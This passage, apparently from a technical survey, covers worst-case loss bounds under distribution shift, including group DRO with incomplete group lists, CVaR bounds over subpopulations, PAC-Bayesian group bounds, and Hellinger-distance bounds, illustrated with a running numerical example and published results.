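The condition holds in a group if one of the models gives the more likely label everywhere in it and the label probabilities stay a fixed distance away from one half. For general losses, it also holds if the group's best model beats, by a fixed margin, every model that differs from it in each part of the group whose members belong to all the same groups. If the groups are women and people over 65, for example, the best model for women must win by that margin among both younger and older women. Sun and colleagues show that winning by a fixed margin among women overall isn't enough,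 because in some such problems no method can beat the slower rate.

Building the predictor doesn't require knowing which groups satisfy the condition. The algorithm gives a weight to every pair of a model and a group, and a pair counts only for cases in its group. It goes through the sample once, increases the weights of pairs that do well, and averages the weights over all the steps. The same predictor gets the faster rate in groups that satisfy the condition and the slower rate in the others.

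This is compatible with the lower bound of Hanashiro and colleagues. If $k$ groups of equal size don't overlap, each has $n/k$ of the cases. Reaching an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ in every group then takes about $k\ln(Nk)/\varepsilon$ cases, roughly as many as learning each group separately. The condition improves the dependence on $\varepsilon$ but not on the number of groups.

### Bounds computed from the training data

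None of these results gives a usable number for a particular trained model, since OPT is unknown and the constants are large, but PAC-Bayesian bounds do. The developer chooses a probability distribution over models, the *prior*, without looking at the learning sample. Training on that sample produces a second distribution, the *posterior*, and the bound gets looser as the posterior moves away from the prior.

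*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies this to groups. Its *constrained f-entropic risk* is the largest average loss over all target shares that satisfy two limits. No group's share may exceed $1/\alpha$ times its reference share, and the shares must stay within a set distance of the reference shares, measured by a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler. The first limit alone gives CVaR, which is 0.124 in the running example when no group's share can more than triple.

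For a single model $h$ drawn from the posterior, the bound is

$$\mathcal R(h)\ \le\ \hat{\mathcal R}(h)+\sqrt{\sum_i p_i\,\frac{D(h)+\ln(2k\sqrt{n_i}/\delta)}{2\alpha n_i}} ,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample and the draw. Here $\hat{\mathcal R}(h)$ is the risk measured on the learning sample, $p_i$ is a group's reference share, and $D(h)$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the posterior makes $h$ than the prior did, or zero if that is negative. The factor $1/\alpha$ appears because no group can count for more than $1/\alpha$ times its reference share in the worst case. The bound requires independent cases, losses between 0 and 1, and groups that don't overlap and all appear in the sample.

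Suppose a trained model has the running example's error rates on a learning sample of 10,000 cases, with $\alpha=1/3$ and $\delta=0.05$. The bound is 0.186 if $D(h)=0$, 0.345 if $D(h)=100$, and 0.80 if $D(h)=1000$. For a fixed model with the same results on held-out cases, the exact binomial limits give a bound of 0.142.

Atbir and colleagues trained small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 128 units, to minimise such bounds directly. They used half of the training data for the prior and the other half for the posterior and the bound. The prior and posterior were both Gaussians centred on a set of network weights, with variance $10^{-6}$. Because the variance is so small, moving the weights by a total distance of 0.01 adds about 50 to $D(h)$, and moving them by 0.1 adds about 5,000. The posterior training ran for ten passes with a step size of only $10^{-8}$, so the weights can hardly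 have moved, and the second half of the data served almost as a held-out test of a network trained on the first half.

The next table shows how much the formula adds to the measured risk on two of their datasets, with the classes as groups, $D(h)=0$ and $\delta=0.05$. The added amounts account for their choice among 60 priors.

| $\alpha$ | Oilspill: 375 learning cases, about 15 in the rare class | Mammography: 4,473 learning cases, about 90 in the rare class |
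|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 1.68 | 0.51 |

At $\alpha=0.01$, the rare class can make up the entire target in both datasets, and the Oilspill bound is vacuous. On the four most imbalanced datasets, the group-based bound was the smallest of the three bounds compared for $\alpha$ up to 0.3. Training with it also gave the best F-score, which combines precision with the fraction of positive cases found. But the bound is a poor guide to choosing $\alpha$, because the value with the lowest bound did not have the best F-score in 68 of 76 comparisons. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the bound partly because the bound then covers only smaller shifts.

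On synthetic data, Atbir and colleagues kept one class at 50 cases while the other grew, and the bound still approached the measured risk. This is surprising because the 50 cases became no more informative. The same effect probably explains the result, since the class's share of the data shrank, and so did the largest share the bound allowed it to have.

A second bound in the paper treats every case as its own group. It bounds the average risk measured on new samples of the same size. For CVaR, that average is never above the true risk and is usually below it, so this isn't a valid bound on the true risk.

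### Large neural networks

The VC dimension of a neural network grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of weights. If $d$ is ten million and $\varepsilon=0.05$, then $d/\varepsilon^2$ is four billion labelled cases, and ten groups add only 4,000. In theory, then, extra groups require relatively few additional labels, but this helps only developers who already have billions. The proof also requires step 2 to find a model within $\varepsilon/100$ of the best for each mixture, which nobody can normally verify for a large network.

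Large networks can often fit their training data perfectly with far fewer cases. If developers measure the group losses on those same cases, every loss is zero and the weights stop changing, however badly the network does on new cases from group C. Sagawa and colleagues, who trained the waterbird classifier, add a penalty that estimates the gap between training loss and true loss. Atbir and colleagues point out that this penalty depends mainly on a setting the developer has to tune, so it can help the network do better on C without guaranteeing anything.

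For a large network, held-out cases from each group are the most practical basis for a bound, because the resulting bound does not depend on the number of weights.

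## Bounding the loss over groups that nobody has labelled

Held-out cases from each group bound the loss only for groups that somebody has listed and recorded. Hospitals might not record a rare subtype of a disease, and lenders in the United States are usually not allowed to ask loan applicants about race. If the analyst in the running example had listed only groups A and B, the analyst would have calculated a worst-group loss of 0.10, even though the model gets 30% of cases in group C wrong.

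### Training with a group missing from the list

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a proposition about group DRO with an incomplete list. Suppose the population consists of at least two non-overlapping groups, each with a positive share, and let $h_0$ be the model with the lowest average loss. Then there is at least one group whose omission from the list has one of two consequences:

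- $h_0$ already has the lowest possible worst-group loss over the remaining groups, so group DRO cannot improve on it there.
- Some model with the lowest worst-group loss over the remaining groups does worse than $h_0$ on the omitted group.

The main step of the proof concerns models whose group losses differ from those of $h_0$. Such a model must be worse than $h_0$ in at least one group, because otherwise its average loss would be lower. Suppose group DRO picks such a model with the full list of groups, and we then omit a group where it is worse than $h_0$. Either the model is still a best choice for the remaining groups, or the new best choices are at least as bad as it is on the omitted group, since otherwise group DRO would have picked them with the full list too. A separate argument covers the case in which $h_0$ is best for the full list.

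The proposition doesn't say which group has this property or how large the harm is. Suppose the developer can choose among three models:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.068 |
| Model 2 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.072 |
| Model 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.085 |

If only models 1 and 3 are available and C is missing from the list, group DRO picks model 3, and C's error rate rises from 0.30 to 0.45. If only models 1 and 2 are available, the same omission does no harm, because model 2 is better for C as well. The proposition still holds in that case, but only because group DRO picks model 2 when A is left off the list, which raises A's error rate from 0.04 to 0.06. That is still the lowest error rate of the three groups.

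Gourabathina and colleagues also simulated the harmful case. Their data had two misleading features whose relation to the label in the listed groups was reversed in the unlisted group, and group DRO gave the unlisted group no weight. With one to three listed groups, accuracy in the unlisted group was 14 to 40 percentage points lower than after ordinary training. On real data, an incomplete list helped. For CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, they listed groups for one identity at a time, such as Muslim. The lowest accuracy over all identity groups, including the unlisted ones, rose from 48.0% with ordinary training to between 62.9% and 66.7% with group DRO. An incomplete list can therefore help in training, but it gives no bound for the missing groups.

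### Every subpopulation above a minimum size

An analyst who cannot list the groups can set a minimum size instead. Li and colleagues, whose warfarin example came up earlier, choose a set of recorded attributes $Z$ and consider every subpopulation of $Z$ values that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the source. (Subbaswamy and colleagues used the letter $Z$ for variables that stay fixed. Here it stands for the attributes whose distribution may change.) A distribution $Q_Z$ belongs to the set if

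$$P_Z=a\,Q_Z+(1-a)\,Q'_Z\qquad\text{for some } a\ge\alpha \text{ and some distribution } Q'_Z .$$

This is the same as requiring that no value of $Z$ become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as in the source. The distribution of everything else, given $Z$, stays fixed.

Let $\mu(z)$ be the average loss among cases with $Z=z$. For any number $\eta$, and with $(x)_+$ meaning $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

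$$\mathbb E_Q[\mu(Z)]\ \le\ \eta+\mathbb E_Q\bigl[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\bigr]\ \le\ \eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_P\bigl[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\bigr].$$

The first step drops negative terms, and the second uses the limit of $1/\alpha$. Every choice of $\eta$ therefore gives a valid bound. Both inequalities become equalities when $\eta$ is the cutoff above which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the population lies and $Q$ consists of exactly that fraction. The smallest value of the right-hand side is thus the sharp bound, and it equals the CVaR of $\mu(Z)$:

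$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu)=\min_\eta\Bigl\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_P\bigl[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

This minimisation over a single number is the *dual* of the original maximisation over distributions. In the running example, let $Z$ be the group and $\alpha=0.20$. The worst fifth of the population contains all of C and three fifths of B, so the bound is (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.10)/0.20 = 0.15. The dual gives the same value at $\eta=0.10$, while $\eta=0.04$ gives 0.18, a bound that is valid but not sharp.

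The bound covers every subpopulation that $Z$ can define and that makes up at least a fifth of the source, including those nobody has thought of. If losses are never negative, a smaller subpopulation with share $p$ has a weaker bound, equal to $\alpha/p$ times the original. For a group with a 5% share, the weaker bound is 0.60.

### The choice of attributes

The same model and $\alpha$ can give very different bounds depending on $Z$. If the analyst also records image quality, group C splits into poor images (2% of the population, error rate 0.60) and good ones (3%, error rate 0.10). Group B splits into poor images (5%, error rate 0.30) and good ones (20%, error rate 0.05). In group A, the error rate does not depend on quality.

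| $\alpha$ | $Z$ = group | $Z$ = group and image quality | $Z$ = full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.136 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1 |

In the last column, $Z$ contains all the inputs and the label. These determine whether the model is right, so $\mu(Z)$ is always 0 or 1, and the worst subpopulation contains as many misclassified cases as possible. The bound is then the average error divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1, where it is vacuous.

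Adding attributes to $Z$ can never lower the bound, because every subpopulation that the coarser attributes define is still in the set. Leaving out an attribute that shifts makes the bound invalid. If the target has many poor images, for example, the figures in the column for groups alone no longer hold. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) deals with variables that nobody has recorded, such as income in a model that predicts reoffending. It assumes that knowing the missing variable would change the expected loss of any kind of case by at most $\delta$. The worst-case loss can then rise by at most $\delta$, so with $\delta=0.05$ the bound of 0.15 becomes 0.20.

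Li and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ by the smallest group that matters, such as the 5% of patients in the warfarin data who are aged 50 or over and of the least common race. If no size seems natural, the analyst can choose an acceptable loss and report $\alpha^\star$, the smallest $\alpha$ at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. A small $\alpha^\star$ is good because it means only small subpopulations can have an unacceptable loss. For an acceptable error rate of 0.20, $\alpha^\star$ is 0.10 when $Z$ is the group, 0.17 when $Z$ also includes image quality, and 0.34 when $Z$ is the full case.

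### The two-stage estimator

When $Z$ is a short list of groups, the analyst can measure $\mu$ directly in each one. With many attributes, or continuous ones such as age, hardly any two cases have the same $Z$, and each case shows only its own loss, not the average loss of similar cases. Using the observed losses in place of $\mu(Z)$ would give the full-case bound. Li and colleagues instead predict the loss from $Z$ and then average the worst predictions:

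1. Divide the held-out cases into $K$ equal parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, fit a model $\hat\mu(Z)$ that predicts the loss, and find the cutoff $\hat q$ that a fraction $\alpha$ of its predictions exceed.
3. On the part set aside, compute the CVaR of the predicted losses.
4. Add the correction $\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_i \mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat q\}\,\bigl(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\bigr)$, where $\ell_i$ is the observed loss of case $i$ and $m$ is the number of cases in this part.
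5. Repeat with each part in turn and average the results.

Suppose the fitted model predicts losses of 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20 for groups A, B and C. With $\alpha=0.20$, step 3 gives 0.14. The observed losses of the selected cases average 0.15, so step 4 adds 0.01 and gives the correct result, 0.15. Whenever exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases pass the cutoff, steps 3 and 4 add up to the average observed loss of the selected cases. Prediction errors then matter only if they change which cases are selected.

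This also means the estimate tends to be too low. The selected cases are a sample from a real subpopulation of size $\alpha$, whose expected loss cannot exceed that of the worst subpopulation of that size. If the fitted model wrongly ranked B above C, the estimate would be 0.10 instead of 0.15. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that their estimator has a similar problem, because a loss predictor that smooths its output can miss small regions with high losses.

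With a good predictor, the shortfall is small. If the predictions are off by at most $e$, only cases with a true $\mu$ close to the cutoff can fall on the wrong side. The number of such cases and the error each one adds are both roughly proportional to $e$, so the total error is roughly proportional to $e^2$. The purpose of the correction is to achieve this, since the error would otherwise be proportional to $e$. Statisticians call such an estimator *debiased*, although the correction removes only the first-order part of the bias.

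Li and colleagues prove that their estimate has an approximately normal error of order $1/\sqrt n$ under these conditions:

- The largest error of $\hat\mu$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/3}$, and the error in the cutoff does too.
- The losses have bounded variance given $Z$.
- The values of $\mu(Z)$ are spread continuously around the cutoff.

In the running example, the third condition fails when $Z$ is the group, because the cutoff falls inside group B, where every case has $\mu=0.10$. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle this problem by adding a little random noise to the predicted losses.

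The resulting confidence intervals are valid only for large samples. Another theorem by Li and colleagues holds for any sample size, even when a large neural network predicts the loss, but its margin is too wide to use. With losses between 0 and 1, $\alpha=0.20$, five parts and 10,000 cases, the margin for one part at 95% confidence is 2.6 times an unspecified constant, even with the best possible loss predictor. An analyst who needs a safer figure can report the full-case CVaR next to the estimate. In the example, the true worst case lies between these two numbers, 0.15 and 0.34, apart from sampling error.

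### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues used the estimator to compare four models that predict warfarin doses for 4,788 patients: linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees. $Z$ contained all the inputs, including age, race and genetic markers. Linear regression did about as well as the others even on the worst 5% of patients, which is a reason to prefer the simplest model. But all four models had much higher squared error on those patients than on average, by up to a factor of six.

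A second experiment used four neural networks that classified land use in satellite images. Three had learned general image features from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the fourth used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Li and colleagues estimated the worst-case losses on images from before 2014, then checked the estimates against images from 2016 to 2018.

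| Model | Loss, early images | Loss, later images | Accuracy, later images | Loss, later images of Africa | Accuracy, later images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 3.08 | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 5.41 | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 4.46 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 5.61 | 31% |

On the early images, the DenseNet with invariant training, a method that penalises features whose relation to the label varies between regions or years, had the lowest average loss. The CLIP-based model had the lowest estimated worst-case loss, and its advantage grew as $\alpha$ got smaller. On the later images, the CLIP-based model was the best by every measure in the table. This is encouraging evidence that the estimate can rank models, although only four were compared. The estimates could rank models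 correctly without being valid upper bounds on the later losses.

### Holding part of the population fixed

Subbaswamy and colleagues apply the same approach to their scheme of mutable and immutable variables. Their estimator selects the worst fraction $\alpha$ separately for each value of the immutable variables, so the cutoff $\eta$ becomes a function of those variables.

In the image-quality example, suppose that quality may change but the group shares may not. With $\alpha=0.20$, the worst fifth of group C and the worst fifth of group B both consist of poor images, with error rates of 0.60 and 0.30 respectively. Group A's error rate stays at 0.04. The bound is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.133, compared with 0.175 when the group shares may also change.

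The two research teams disagree about whether Subbaswamy and colleagues' estimator is debiased. It has the same correction term as Li and colleagues' estimator, but it estimates the cutoff function $\hat\eta$ separately and inserts it into the formula, instead of minimising over $\eta$ at the end. Li and colleagues object that errors in $\hat\eta$ then need their own correction, and they consider the published proof incorrect.

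A short calculation suggests that no further correction is necessary. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\eta$ are treated as given, the expected value of the estimate is

$$\mathbb E_P\Bigl[\hat\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu\ge\hat\eta\}\,(\mu-\hat\eta)\Bigr].$$

When $\hat\mu$ is correct, this is the quantity that the dual minimises, and its minimum is at the true cutoff, so a small error in $\hat\eta$ has no first-order effect. When $\hat\eta$ is correct, the expression is largest if $\hat\mu$ puts every case on the right side of the cutoff, so a small error in $\hat\mu$ has no first-order effect either. The estimator thus seems to be debiased under the stated conditions, even if some steps of the published proof need repair. The direction of the remaining errors also matters for an upper bound, since errors in $\hat\mu$ lower the estimate while errors in $\hat\eta$ raise it.

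### Training for unknown subpopulations

A developer can also train a model to have a low worst-case loss over all subpopulations of a minimum size. The simplest method, CVaR training, minimises the average of the largest individual losses. This corresponds to taking the full case as $Z$, and random noise can easily distort the result.

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a line through the origin that predicts $Y$ from $X$. In 85% of cases, $X$ is between 0 and 1 and $Y$ equals $X$ plus random noise with standard deviation 1. In the other 15%, $X$ is between −1 and 0 and $Y$ is exactly $-X$. The loss is the absolute error. A line with slope 1 fits the majority best, with an average loss of 0.80, but its average loss in the minority is 1.00. With $\alpha=0.15$, the CVaR of the individual losses is about 1.89, and about three quarters of the cases it averages over are majority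 cases with unusually large noise. If $Z$ is $X$ alone, the CVaR of the average loss given $Z$ is about 1.16, much closer to the minority's loss.

To train for the second quantity, the developer needs the average loss at each $X$. Duchi and colleagues first consider collecting several labels for each input, for example from different annotators. With $n$ inputs and $m$ labels per input, the error in the estimated worst case is of order $1/\sqrt{\min(n,m)}$, so ten labels per input still leave a large error.

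Their main method needs only one label per input. It assumes that the average loss changes smoothly with $X$ and gives similar weights to neighbouring cases, so a single noisy case cannot receive a large weight by itself. Restricting the weights in this way could miss the worst subpopulation, so they minimise a larger quantity instead:

$$\min_{\eta\ge0}\Bigl\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb E_P\bigl[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+^p\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/p}\Bigr\},\qquad 1<p\le2 .$$

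With $p=1$, this would be the CVaR. A larger $p$ makes the bound easier to estimate but looser. In the running example, with the group in place of $X$ and $\alpha=0.20$, $p=2$ gives 0.30, which is twice the sharp bound of 0.15 and equal to the worst-group loss.

The guarantee for the trained model improves very slowly with more data when there are many inputs, because its error term is of order $n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For $p=2$ and $d=10$, halving the error term takes about 2,000 times as many cases. For a one-sided guarantee that the computed value is not too low, the error term shrinks at the faster rate of $n^{-1/4}$.

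The method did better in simulations than these rates suggest. With up to ten input variables, about 500 cases were enough for it to beat both ordinary training and CVaR-type training on the worst 5% of the population. With 50 variables, it beat both once it had about 1,000 cases. But the researchers chose the smoothness setting using 1,000 extra cases with 100 labels each, which few developers could obtain.

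### Restricting the search to simple groups

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) relies on simplicity rather than smoothness. It assumes that, among cases with the same label, a group that may become more common differs from the rest by some simple feature, such as the background of a photograph. Training is again a game in which an opponent raises the weights of cases with high losses, but this opponent has no list of groups and can use only weighting rules with short descriptions.

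Formally, the developer fixes a probability distribution $\pi$ over weighting rules before seeing the data. The opponent may average the rules under any distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi$ is at most $\gamma$. In practice, the opponent is a very small neural network that receives the label and the image features computed by the main model. A penalty on the network's size or on the information it uses replaces the limit $\gamma$.

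The table gives worst-group accuracy on three datasets. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Just Train Twice is a simpler method that trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the cases it got wrong.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| CVaR | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
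| Just Train Twice | 86.6% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Simple groups, size penalty | 86.4% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

Restricting the opponent closed most of the gap between CVaR training and group DRO, but Just Train Twice did equally well. On two datasets where the test data came from new hospitals or later years instead of known groups, the restricted method did about as well as ordinary training.

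The paper's theory gives little help in bounding the loss of a particular model. One theorem limits how far the solution can be from the ideal one, with a bound of order $(M/\alpha)(1-n^{-\gamma})$ for losses up to $M$. With $\gamma=1$ and $n=10{,}000$ cases, the second factor is 0.9999, so the bound is vacuous unless the hidden constant is very small. Restricting the uncertainty set to simple groups also removes targets from it, so the worst-case loss over those groups can be too low if the real shift follows a complicated pattern.

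### Whether the bounds are too pessimistic

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* argues that unrestricted methods protect against contrived groups, such as a collection of mislabelled cases. Suppose a perfect model is tested on data in which 2% of the labels are wrong at random. With $\alpha=0.05$ and the full case as $Z$, the bound on its error rate is 0.40, although no real population would have so many labelling mistakes. If $Z$ contains only attributes unrelated to the mistakes, the bound is 0.02. The criticism is therefore justified when $Z$ is the full case, but much weaker when $Z$ is well chosen.

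Results were consistent with this when random label errors were added to the Waterbirds and CelebA training data. The method with simple groups performed clearly better on the worst group than CVaR training and Just Train Twice, and it gave its largest weights to true minority cases more often than either.

CVaR training has mixed results even without added noise. Gourabathina and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on seven datasets, including two of hospital patients (GRACE and MIMIC-IV), one of chest X-rays (CheXpert) and one of sentence pairs (MultiNLI). The last column shows the effect of using group labels to tune CVaR training.

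| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | CVaR, no group labels | CVaR, tuned with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3% | 88.7% | 88.9% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 38.3% | 76.2% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 60.2% | 62.2% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 62.9% | 68.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 48.2% | 63.0% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 50.2% | 50.2% |

Without group labels, CVaR training was better than ordinary training on three datasets, about equal on one and worse on three. On MIMIC-IV, tuning alone accounts for a difference of 38 percentage points, so a pessimistic objective cannot be the whole explanation. Just Train Twice also depends on tuning, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% with group labels for tuning and 71.2% without. Someone with no group labels should therefore not expect the accuracy that papers report for methods tuned with them.

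Subbaswamy and colleagues directly tested whether worst-case estimates for a fixed model are too pessimistic. They used a model from Hospital A that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hospital A gave a certain laboratory test to 11% of its emergency patients, while Hospital B gave it to 23% of a similar group. They held demographics and disease fixed, let test ordering change, and found that a worst-case subpopulation with a testing rate of 23% made up 39% of Hospital A's patients. The model's accuracy at Hospital B was close to the estimate for this subpopulation and well inside its 95% confidence interval.

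The worst case was therefore realistic for these two hospitals, although the researchers needed Hospital B's testing rate to choose the 39%. The smaller worst-case subpopulations were also easy to interpret, because the link between having sepsis and getting the test was weaker in them. So the model is likely to do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, and a reviewer can check whether a given hospital does this.

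## Allowing the data inside each group to change

Once the data inside a group change, the group's loss on the source no longer applies. Suppose that up to 0.10 of the share can move between groups, as before, and that up to 5% of the cases inside each group can turn into any other cases of that group, which is a total variation radius of 0.05 within each group. Each group's error rate can then rise by 0.05, and so can any weighted average of these rates, so the bound in the running example rises from 0.094 to 0.144. The bound is sharp because the 5% could all change from cases the model gets right to cases it gets wrong. The within-group shift adds about twice as much to the error rate as the share shift did.

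When each group has its own limit on how much its data can change, the problem splits into two steps. The first is to compute $W_k$, the largest expected loss that group $k$ can reach within its limit, or an upper bound on it. The second is to maximize $\sum_k q_kW_k$ over the permitted shares, which the earlier methods for share shifts can do with $W_k$ in place of $R_k$.

Separate limits also keep the bound lower than a single limit would. In the example, the worst population is at a total variation distance of about 0.14 from the source. A single limit of that size, with no restriction on how the change is divided between groups and cases, would allow an error rate of about 0.21.

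### A bound from three numbers

Weber and colleagues bound the expected loss over all populations within a Hellinger distance $\rho$ of the source. They treat the model as a black box and use only the mean $m$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the maximum $M$ of its loss. With $c=1-\rho^2$ and $s=\sqrt{1-c^2}$, their Theorem 2.2 is equivalent to

$$\mathbb E_Q[\text{loss}]\ \le\ M-\frac{\bigl(c\,(M-m)-s\,\sigma\bigr)^2}{M-m}.$$

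The proof treats the square root of a population's density as a vector. This vector has length 1 because the density integrates to 1, and the cosine of the angle between two such vectors is $1-H^2$, where $H$ is the Hellinger distance. Let $g$ be $M$ minus the loss, so $g$ has mean $M-m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the source.

1. The vector $g\sqrt p$ consists of $M-m$ times $\sqrt p$ plus a perpendicular part of length $\sigma$. The vector $\sqrt q$ lies at an angle to $\sqrt p$ whose cosine is at least $c$. In the worst case the perpendicular parts point in opposite directions, so the integral of $g\sqrt{pq}$ is at least $c(M-m)-s\sigma$.
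2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that integral is at most $\mathbb E_P[g]\,\mathbb E_Q[g]$. Dividing by $\mathbb E_P[g]=M-m$ gives a lower limit on $\mathbb E_Q[g]$.
3. Subtracting this lower limit from $M$ gives the upper bound on the loss.

The radius has to be small enough that $c(M-m)-s\sigma$ is not negative. At the largest such radius, the bound equals $M$ and is vacuous.

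With 0-1 loss and a radius of 0.124, the bound in the running example is 0.181, compared with 0.094 when only the group shares could change. Weber and colleagues saw this kind of gap when they generated 100,000 random changes in class shares on two datasets, one of small photographs and one of Yelp reviews. Every loss was clearly below the bound, partly because random changes rarely hit the worst case and partly because the bound also covers shifts inside the classes.

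Despite the gap, the formula is sharp for 0-1 loss over the set it describes, because a target can reach it by making all misclassified cases more common in the same proportion. For graded losses, the true worst case can be lower. But no formula that uses only $m$, $\sigma$, $M$ and the radius can improve on this one, because some two-valued loss with the same $m$, $\sigma$ and $M$ reaches the bound.

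A smaller variance lowers the bound. If a graded loss has mean 0.068, maximum 1 and standard deviation 0.05, the bound at radius 0.124 is 0.114. With zero variance, the bound would still be 0.096, because the set includes populations in which 3% of the cases are new and have a loss of 1.

In practice, $m$ and $\sigma$ are estimated from a sample, so Weber and colleagues add a Hoeffding margin for the mean and a similar margin for the variance. Their bounds hold with 99% confidence and don't depend on the network's size. They computed non-vacuous bounds for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, and for language models on reviews and sentence pairs.

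The bound was nearly exact in a test on coloured handwritten digits. The researchers made colour reveal the class in the source, then reversed the colours in a fraction $t$ of the target. The classifier was perfect on the source and failed on the reversed images. In this setup, the squared Hellinger distance is $1-\sqrt{1-t}$, and the bound for a perfect classifier is exactly $t$, which is also the true error rate of a model that gets every reversed image wrong.

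The method also works for the fraction of ill–healthy pairs that a model ranks correctly, where the simple argument about mixtures of groups failed. Weber and colleagues treat each pair as a single case. If the ill and the healthy patients each shift by at most $\rho$, the pairs shift by at most $\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$, so a radius of 0.10 for patients becomes 0.141 for pairs.

An analyst who applies the formula separately to each group can combine it with the share shift in the running example:

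| | Source error | Total variation 0.05 inside groups | Hellinger 0.05 inside groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.04 | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| Group B | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.146 |
| Group C | 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.367 |
| Bound when 0.10 of the share can move | 0.094 | 0.144 | 0.135 |

A total variation limit adds the same amount to every group's worst-case loss. A Hellinger limit adds more to groups whose loss varies more, so group C's rises the most.

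### One budget for share shifts and within-group shifts

Kang and colleagues use a single Hellinger radius for both kinds of change. Their Theorem 3 extends the fairness problem with equal base rates, where the group with attribute value $s$ and label $y$ has the target share $a_sb_y$. Let $x_{s,y}$ be the squared overlap between a group's source and target distributions, which is 1 if the group doesn't change. Weber and colleagues' formula then becomes

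$$W_{s,y}=R_{s,y}+2\sigma_{s,y}\sqrt{x_{s,y}(1-x_{s,y})}+(1-x_{s,y})\Bigl(M-R_{s,y}-\frac{\sigma_{s,y}^2}{M-R_{s,y}}\Bigr),$$

and the problem is to maximise

$$\sum_{s,y}a_sb_y\,W_{s,y}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{s,y}\sqrt{p_{s,y}\,a_sb_y\,x_{s,y}}\ \ge\ 1-\rho^2 .$$

If the shares are fixed, $W_{s,y}$ is a concave function of $x_{s,y}$, and standard software reliably finds the maximum. The shares are harder to optimize because they multiply each other and $W_{s,y}$. Kang and colleagues therefore divide the range of each share into $T$ intervals and solve one convex problem for every combination of intervals. In each problem, they use the upper end of an interval where a larger share would raise the total and the lower end where it would reduce it. Each answer is at least as high as the true maximum for its combination, so the largest answer is a valid bound. This also avoids the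 local maxima that can cause problems when only the shares shift.

With two attribute values and two labels, two shares are free, so $T=100$ means solving 10,000 small problems. Ten attribute values and ten labels leave 18 shares free, so even $T=10$ would mean solving $10^{18}$ problems.

The bound can be loose for two reasons. The grid adds some slack, which disappears as $T$ grows, and the formula for $W_{s,y}$ adds more if the loss isn't 0-1. Kang and colleagues attribute the visible gap between their bound and the losses on 30,000 random targets to this formula. This can't explain the gap for the error rate, because the formula is exact for 0-1 loss. The targets are a more likely cause. The researchers made them by mixing each group with data from a second population, and these mixtures fall short of the worst case unless the model gets all of that data wrong.

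A shared radius makes the other restrictions less useful. In the earlier diagnostic example with ill and healthy men and women, the bound at radius 0.30 was 0.179 when only the shares could change. When the data inside the groups can change too, a target with a quarter of its members in each group can reach an error rate of 0.408, so the bound must be at least that high. Without any requirement on the base rates, the bound would be 0.447. Most of the allowed shift makes errors more common inside the groups, which requiring equal base rates hardly prevents. An analyst who considers such changes unlikely can add a lower limit on each $x_{s,y}$, and the individual problems remain convex.

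### Moving cases by a distance

Hellinger distance treats a slightly changed case as an entirely new one. If a hospital's new scanner makes every image a little brighter, the source and target may have no images in common, and the Hellinger distance is then 1, its maximum. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a generally reliable way to estimate this distance from samples of complex data. Wasserstein distance instead measures how far cases have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a slight change in brightness is a small shift.

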